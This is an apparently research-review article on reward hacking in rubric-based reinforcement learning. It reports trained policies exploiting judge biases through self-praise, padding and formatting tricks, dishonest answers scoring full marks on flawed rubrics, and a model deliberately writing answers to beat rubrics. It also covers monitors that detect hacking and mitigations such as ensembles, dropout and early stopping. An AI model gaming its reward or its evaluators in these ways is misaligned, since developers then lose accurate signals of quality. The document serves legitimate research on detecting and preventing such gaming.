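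How hard a pattern is to produce probably matters too. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, it managed the lexical one every time, the warm tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part format only 66% of the time. Format was also the only bias that spread slowly once hacking had begun. On VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, the lexical bias went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

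A larger bonus made the spread start earlier but barely changed its speed. GRPO would produce this result because it divides by the standard deviation. Developers therefore can't assume that a small bias in the judge will have a small effect.

### Is an undiscovered bias safe?

The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns are so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed much more training to find them. They did not extend the runs, so it is unclear whether the policy would eventually have exploited these biases.

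The other six settings show how much this depends on when training stops. At step 60, all eight would have looked safe. Three would have shown hacking at step 200 and four at step 450, but even then the two self-praise biases, which did the most damage, would have gone unnoticed. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained for 300 updates, and Goel and colleagues used a policy from update 100. Their models and judges were different, so these onsets don't carry over directly, but runs of those lengths can end well before a policy finds a harmful bias.

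A bias that is harmless on one task may be easy for the policy to find on another. The policy exploited each of the four biases on at least one dataset, including the tone bias on HealthBench by step 68 and the format bias on VerInstruct. A developer who reuses a judge that worked well on one task could therefore be using a judge with a flaw that task didn't expose.

Searching a policy's answers for the pattern gives only limited reassurance. If a pattern is absent from 100,000 independent answers, its rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, but only for the policy that wrote them. Further training changes the policy, and with enough optimization a pattern too rare to notice can come to dominate its answers, as in the earlier example of the one-in-a-million exploit. A larger model might also produce the three-part format more reliably than Qwen3-4B did.

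Watching for the onset of hacking is more practical. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones and looks for patterns that spread as scores rise. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores or the nature of the bias. The better of two versions found hacking in all six runs where it occurred and dated its onset to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents a run. Simpler monitors, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed three of the six. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had only one added bias, usually one that left an obvious trace, such as a stock phrase at the end of an answer.

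## Is a more accurate judge enough?

A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes for training to exploit, but even a judge that marks every criterion in a rubric correctly can give the wrong reward if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed their experiments to measure marking mistakes and missing criteria separately.

### A weak judge and a strong one

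They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. Each subject had two runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. All the runs used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01).

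The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the researchers compared each judge's marks on the policy's answers with the panel's majority verdict.

| Judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
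| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges passed unmet criteria more often than they failed met ones, and training tends to amplify wrongful passes.

### How much of the new credit is wrong?

Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate to estimate how much of a rising score was undeserved. Every 25 updates, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge passed this time but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if an answer newly earns credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member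 passes it, so the rate is conservative.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the new credit no longer reflected better answers. The 65% refers only to new credit, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the policy's total reward was undeserved. The rate can also rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. A judge that errs at random will pass some criteria by mistake at every check, and once real improvements run out, those mistakes make up more of the new credit.

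In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained against the weak judge rose from 25% of the available points to 38% by update 250, then fell to 36% by update 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

Results on HealthBench were similar. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at update 200 and fell to 27.7% by update 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing a quarter of the gain, but the scores they list give a loss of 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at update 350 and was at 31.6% at update 450. On this benchmark, the weak judge caused a slow decline that left the policy well above its starting point, and using the strong judge prevented nearly all of that decline.

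Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. Policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The contrast between the judges is unlikely to be chance alone, because it is large and appears in both subjects.

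A greater concern is that the panel consists of models. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel isn't necessarily right. The experts had also marked answers by older GPT-4 models rather than by these policies. A panel that is reliable on ordinary answers could still share a training judge's blind spots, as the reference judge did in some of the runs by Liu and colleagues.

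### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then grouped the explanations to find out what kind of mistakes the policies were exploiting.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed answers that met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require an answer to say that air scatters sunlight and that it scatters blue light most, and the judge might pass an answer that makes only the first point. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer merely implied. For example, it might count a mention of rainbows as saying that sunlight contains all colours. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related but different claim, such as that air reflects blue light.

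The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. GPT-5.4 was told to ignore the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each mistake, which may make the runs look more alike than they were. But in all of these mistakes, the judge rewards an answer for coming close to what the rubric requires. A policy can learn to come close on almost any prompt, without discovering a strange phrase or format.

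### Tracking progress without a panel

Having three leading models check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had the policy write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.3 and −0.9, the gap is −0.4. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy has learned to answer as it would with the rubric.

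Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under both weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, when the panel's score also levelled off.

The gap is useful because seeing the rubric makes a large difference. In medicine, the untrained model earned 75% of the panel's points when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score the weak judge's policy reached without it. But the gap only measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so if the rubric doesn't cover padding, the gap can close while the answers become more padded.

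### Which answers must a judge get right?

A judge's agreement rate counts all answers equally, but errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most, because training makes those answers more common.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues analyze a policy that gets the highest possible proxy score for its KL divergence from the starting policy. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting policy's answers, and assume that a flawed judge gives the same set of scores as a perfect one, but to the wrong answers. Under these assumptions, the divergence depends only on the strength of the KL penalty, not on which mistakes the judge makes.

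The table applies their formula to four invented judges, one perfect and three flawed. The second column gives the share of answer pairs the judge ranks correctly. The columns after it give the chance that an answer from the trained policy is better than one from the starting policy.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | 0.7 nats | 2.0 nats | 2.9 nats | 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 81% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
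| Reverses the order of the best tenth | 99% | 80% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Reverses the order of everything except the best tenth | 19% | 49% | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Puts the worst tenth above all the rest | 82% | 51% | 19% | 9% | 9% |

Beyond about 2.4 nats, a judge that ranks 19% of pairs correctly trains a better policy than one that ranks 99% correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the best answers. The table also shows that confusing excellent answers with very good ones does fairly little harm, since even the worst answer in the top tenth is better than nine out of ten answers. The policy collapses only if the judge ranks bad answers near the top.

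Zhang and colleagues then tried to create rubrics that better distinguished between good answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, compared the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by strong models, and added criteria that separated them. For a patient with serious symptoms, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. In the most thorough version, it repeated this with four pairs of answers from a varied set of models.

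The researchers used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. Training on the refined rubrics instead of the original ones raised its win rate against a stronger model from 22% to 34% and its HealthBench score from 30.0% to 35.1%. In longer runs, the performance of policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then fell rapidly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases. HealthBench is better evidence because doctors wrote its criteria.

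Even the refined rubrics were far from accurate on high-quality answers. They matched GPT-4.1's preference on 48% of pairs of such answers, up from 40% before refinement, and on 70% of pairs of weaker answers, up from 66%. Ties count as errors, so 40% isn't worse than guessing, but it does show that rubrics often fail to separate two good answers.

Ties are a problem in themselves because GRPO can't learn from the difference between two answers with equal scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false marks in all four settings, but they caused fewer ties and produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Some of the differences between policies were small, such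 as 26.9% against 26.1% on HealthBench, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

Other experiments also found that the more capable judge doesn't always train the better policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a policy that scored 0.643 on science questions, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts trained one that scored 0.594. But GPT-4o both labeled the classifier's training data and graded the final test, so the classifier's policy may have scored higher because the classifier had learned to grade like GPT-4o. *QUBRIC* (2026) tried three judge models with the same rubrics and got policies of comparable quality. If changing the judge makes little difference, the rubric may be limiting the policy.

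### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the policy from the medical run with the strong judge. On 500 prompts, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

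They also rated the answers without the rubric, from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A more accurate judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

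These verdicts depend on the instructions that replaced the rubric. The panel had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. It also had to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same share of false claims. That may be the right standard for medical advice, where every false claim could hurt someone, but it means the reversal is partly due to how the researchers defined quality.

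The reversal also changes what the HealthBench results mean. HealthBench uses rubrics too, and the policy trained against the strong judge gained about ten points on it. But when the panel rated answers to HealthBench's prompts without a rubric, the trained policy got 4.41 overall and the untrained model got 4.64. The strong judge seemed to prevent a decline on HealthBench, but there may have been a slight decline of another kind that the benchmark did not measure.

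### Points for saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too much credit for including things. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require checking correctness or the absence of something undesirable carried only 8.6%. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts a good answer should contain.

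The policy's answers changed as this explanation predicts. They went from meeting 28% of the presence criteria to 43%, and from 26% to 60% of those about disclaimers. The share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Their average length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the policy's answers to a prompt met more of the presence criteria, they also tended to be longer and contain more false claims, although the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

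These are correlations from one policy, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they don't establish a cause. HealthBench offers a little more support. Its rubrics put 76% of their weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the reversal on its prompts was weaker, but the prompts were also different. A proper test would change the rubrics and retrain the policy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, training each policy three times. After medical training with ordinary rubrics, the smaller policy's HealthBench score rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. But its score fell from 54.1% to 26.0% on a separate set of criteria that doctors wrote and that weren't used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the important decision right for the patient. When given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000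 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

The paper attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. When each criterion is scored separately, an answer that misses the key decision can make up the lost points by adding easy items. To check this before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

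They then trained policies on the same criteria, word for word, but grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. If a group has three criteria worth 2 points each, an answer that meets two of them gets 4 points under the usual sum and none under this rule. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so on this measure length was more a symptom than the cause. A fuller version also rewrote each group and added a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It raised the smaller policy's score from 26.0% to 36.8%, still far below the untrained model's 54.1%, so most of the damage remains unrepaired and perhaps unexplained. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each update.

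The reversal didn't occur in every domain. Without a rubric, two judges from different companies both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Both preferred the trained model almost every time in writing, and by a smaller margin in dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Whether the science training appears to have helped therefore depends on which judge is used as the reference, and these results don't settle the question.

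### Rubrics that reward a false answer

Besides missing criteria, a rubric can give points for something wrong. Models now write many rubrics, so *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often these rubrics do this. Each of its 169 tasks demands a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so the only honest answer explains why they can't.

In one task, the answer must give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model that was given only the question and the documents wrote a rubric that gives full marks on prevention for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

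A more accurate judge wouldn't have helped here, because the judge applied the rubric exactly as written. When Qin and colleagues changed the judge model in 60 cases, the verdict on whether the rubric had been exploited stayed the same in every case, though only ten of the cases contained a dishonest answer.

In the full test, one model wrote the rubric, and a second, Claude Opus 5, wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A third model scored this answer against a prepared honest one. Qin and colleagues counted the rubric as exploited if Opus 5's answer scored at least as high as the honest one while breaking a list of rules about what the documents supported. On a set of 150 tasks, Opus 5 exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics taken directly from the lists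 of rules were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but this isn't an independent check, because Qin and colleagues used the same lists to determine what counted as dishonest.

Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the problem without solving it. On the difficult tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for the best model, and from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49% for two others.

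The exploitation rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. On the same set of 45 rubrics and attacks, three such models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. All three flagged every attack counted in the 33%, so it is much more certain that the problem exists than how large it is.

These attacks came from a capable model that could read the rubric and was trying to beat it. A policy in training never sees the rubric and has to find high-scoring answers by trial and error. Qin and colleagues therefore also tried best-of-5 on 18 of the difficult tasks, with answers from a model that hadn't seen the rubric. The generated rubric picked an honest answer in all thirteen tasks that had one. In the other five, every answer was dishonest. Over all 18 tasks, the rubric chose a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The same kind of rubric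 that failed against the attacker thus improved honesty under light selection. However, best-of-5 applies only about 0.8 nats of pressure, and Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rubrics to see whether it would learn to write answers like the attacker's.

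## How far do regularization and early stopping prevent the decline?

Even a strong judge makes errors that training can exploit, so developers also try to limit the damage. Regularization changes the training objective to make exploiting the judge harder or less rewarding, and early stopping ends training before quality falls.

A remedy can delay the policy's peak, raise it, or reduce the decline afterwards. A delay can look like an improvement even when the peak is no higher. Suppose a run gains 10 points by update 500, its peak, and loses 4 of them by update 1,000. Halving the speed of training would move the peak to update 1,000, where the slowed policy would be 4 points ahead. But stopping the original run at update 500 would have produced an equally good policy. Researchers need both the peak and the later scores to separate these effects, but for many experiments they report only the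 final score.

### A penalty for moving away

Training algorithms usually apply the KL penalty answer by answer. From the judge's score for an answer, they subtract

coefficient × ln(current probability / starting probability).

If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, so a penalty coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 0.23 points from the answer's reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities have changed, so it can penalize a policy as much for learning to check facts as for learning to flatter.

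Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty coefficients with a policy and a judge of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in reference score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. In this experiment, the penalty neither raised the peak reference score nor made the decline after it less steep. It could only make the policy settle before it moved that far, which Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

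Gao and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, which also discourages large changes from one update to the next. This slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point and seemed to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they don't know why.

The penalty was a crude remedy in most later experiments. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimization with a single reward model, and the resulting policy was significantly worse than one trained with a weaker penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.01, and their policy still declined under the weak judge. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it didn't help. Lee and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 in their long, successful summarization run, but a single success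 can't show how much the penalty contributed.

The best evidence for the penalty comes from an experiment that combined it with a better judge. When Coste and colleagues replaced the single reward model with a cautious combination of five, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimization, with no notable loss of performance.

### Several judges instead of one

An ensemble is a group of judges whose scores a developer combines into one reward. It helps if the judges make different mistakes, but the result also depends on how the developer combines their scores. Suppose five judges give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, because one judge overrates it. Taking the lowest score instead favours the second answer, 2.5 against 2. Another cautious rule subtracts a multiple of the variance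 from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer gets 1 and the second still gets 2.5.

Coste and colleagues compared these rules in a setting much like that of Gao and colleagues. They used a reference judge with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then used the ensemble for best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers and for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

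With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to over-optimization, even with the flipped labels, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. With clean labels, the ensembles' final reference scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models, and with noisy labels they were up to about 75% higher. Because these are final scores, the gains combine any rise in the peak with a smaller fall after it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but removing it also required the small KL penalty.

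Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after testing ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would share too many mistakes, so they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed about the answers that optimization favours. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same sixteen answers more than half the time.

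Ensembles worked better when their judges were pretrained separately. For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred best-of-n answers to the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the reference score fell most often with single judges and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, which also reached better scores for the same KL divergence. This suggests that diverse ensembles raise the peak score and reduce the decline that follows.

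Ensembles did little about mistakes that all their members made, because disagreement among judges can't reveal a shortcut that every judge rewards. In helpful conversation, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50% after training, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the judges scored factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer claims to get wrong.

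Pretraining five models also takes a lot of computing resources. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers have reduced the resources ensembles need by letting the judges share most of one network or by averaging their parameters into a single model. Judges that share more of a network may make more of the same mistakes.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Another approach, pessimism, is to assume the worst where a judge's score is least reliable. Coste and colleagues' cautious rules do this with several judges. Pessimism is also possible with a single judge, by treating answers as suspect if the starting policy would rarely write them.

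Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied this idea to selection. In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that a good answer is available, but it also brings in more rare answers that the judge might overrate. Their algorithm draws n answers and gives each a weight that increases linearly with its score, or zero if the score is below a cutoff. It then picks an answer at random, in proportion to the weights, instead of always taking the top one. A separate setting controls how steeply the weights rise, so drawing more answers no longer means relying more on the judge's scores.

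This imitates training with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which rises sharply when rare answers become common. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the earlier one-in-a-million exploit, which the judge scores 1 point above all other answers, makes up 99.8% of the ideal policy's answers. With the same coefficient on the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues use, the exploit becomes only 21 times as likely, or 21 in a million. The coefficient would have to fall to about 0.000002 for the exploit to reach half of all answers. The drawback is that a rare answer whose high score is correct also becomes only 21 times as likely.

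Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed setting, the algorithm's quality never drops below a certain floor however many answers it draws, which is not true of best-of-n. Their guarantee also improves faster as the judge becomes more accurate. If the judge's typical error shrinks to an eighth, the limit on how far quality can fall short of the best achievable also shrinks to an eighth, compared with about a quarter for best-of-n with an ideal n.

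Pessimistic selection had a large measured benefit over best-of-n only when the judge was weak. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers to each grade-school math problem from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four judges, best-of-n made the model 5.6% less accurate, in relative terms, than answering once without any selection. Pessimistic selection left it 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error of no change. With the judge that gave the largest improvement, a 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection 12.4%, a difference too small to separate the two methods. Huang and colleagues chose the best setting for their own method but not the best n for best-of-n, so the comparison shows that pessimistic selection protects against drawing too many answers, but doesn't show that it is more accurate than best-of-n with the best n.

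Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report peak and final scores separately. They argue that the earlier method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the judge is likely to misjudge them. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, and they use its error as a penalty on that answer's score.

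This network was trained only on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested on GSM8K, harder math problems (MATH-500), and assorted reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the accuracy at the number of answers where it was highest and at 512 answers, the largest number tried.

| Task | Selection by | Best accuracy | Accuracy at 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Judge alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
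| GSM8K | Judge and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Judge alone | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Judge and penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Judge alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Judge and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised the peak by about 3 points and cut the fall from nearly 8 points to 1.5. But the penalty had to be strong. In a separate comparison, the fall was 7 points when the penalty had 20% of the total weight and 1.3 points when it had 60%.

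On the other two tasks, ignoring the judge and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer worked best. The penalty there was offsetting a judge that did more harm than good. Ordinary answers may also work better on problems with one correct solution than in writing or research, where the best answer can be unusual.

Neither group trained a policy with its method. A penalty on unusual answers should work well against strange text, but many of the exploits that emerged in training were ordinary features, such as lists or comforting phrases. These don't look out of place in an answer, even when half of the answers contain one.

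### Repairing the judge

A developer can also retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers instead of restraining the policy. This can raise the peak, because the policy can learn more from each new judge, and make the decline less severe, because the new judge is trained on answers that the old one overrated. In the earlier simulation of repeated training, this reduced over-optimization but didn't end it. Retraining requires new labels, and if they come from a model that overrates answers using the same exploit, the new judge will learn to overrate them too.

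In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach that uses models to find and fix a rubric's flaws before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate model confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

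Rubrics improved more when a model attempted an actual attack by writing a defective answer than when it only described possible defects. On pairs of answers where the better one was known, rubrics written in a single attempt picked it 70.1% of the time. Describing possible defects raised this to 71.7%, and the full method raised it to 77.1%.

The repaired rubrics also trained better policies. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones. GPT-4.1 judged this test, and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, so the two may have shared some errors. Yang and colleagues report only final scores, so we can't tell whether repair raised the peak or reduced a later decline. Repairing a rubric in advance protects only against exploits that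 the attacking model finds, while retraining a judge during the run uses the exploits the policy has found.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the same judge and criteria, but at each training step it leaves a new random subset of a prompt's criteria out of the reward. At least three criteria always remain, and the reward is the share of their total weight that the answer earns. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

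The algorithm must score every answer in a group on the same selection of criteria, known as a mask, because GRPO learns by comparing the answers. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two identical answers meet the first three and fail the rest. If the algorithm scored one answer on the first three criteria and the other on the last three, one would get 100% and the other 0%. GRPO would then raise the probability of the text for one copy and lower it for the other.

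Dropout, which randomly removes criteria from the rubric, makes the reward for any single trick less reliable. Suppose two answers each score 6 points above the rest of their group, one through a single 6-point criterion and the other through six 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout shouldn't be expected to prevent the decline completely, because the trick still earns a reward on average.

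The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the models' answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The table gives these reference scores for the largest model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 | Science: fall from peak by step 600 |
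|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

In medicine, the run without dropout peaked near step 240, but the training judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising, reaching 72%. Dropping half the criteria barely changed the peak and removed more than half of the later loss. In science, dropout raised the peak by about 2 points and reduced the later decline by about 5 points, but the decline was still steep. All three science runs peaked near step 200, so dropout was not simply slowing the policy down. The gap between the runs without dropout and those with half the criteria dropped persisted when the researchers extended both to two full passes through the data.

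The medical result is not secure, because nearly every setting was run only once. With the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the late average in medicine from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%. The science improvement at 8 billion parameters is much larger, although it also comes from single runs. Dropping too many criteria can hurt. In medicine, removing 60% of them gave a slightly lower late average than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

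Some exploits survive dropout because several criteria in a rubric often reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes both half the time. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

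Even with half the criteria dropped, the training judge overrated the science policy. At step 600, it passed 88% of the criteria, while the reference judge confirmed only 53%, compared with 46% without dropout. Dropout also can only vary the weight on criteria that exist, so if none of them penalizes padding, it won't make the policy concise.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping at the peak would have done more good than dropout in both domains. In the medical runs, the policy trained without dropout peaked at 31.2%, while the policy trained with 50% dropout averaged 30.1% late in training. In the science runs, the figures were 67.5% and 57.4%. A developer who could find the peak would therefore have little need for dropout, which reduces the loss from stopping too late.

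The training judge's score can't show when to stop because it rises both before and after quality peaks. In the medical run, it was rising at step 200, when the policy was improving, and at step 400, when the policy was getting worse. Early stopping needs a measure that falls when quality falls. This could come from people, exact tests or a better judge, and it can be expensive if it is needed only occasionally. Checking every 20 steps for 600 steps takes 30 evaluations. Goel and colleagues chose their checkpoint this way.

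The self-internalization gap can help a developer decide when to stop without a reference judge once training starts, although it measures progress only towards satisfying the rubric. A developer could also measure the KL divergence at the peak of one run and use it as a limit for later runs. But a different judge can move the peak, so the old limit may be too strict or too loose.

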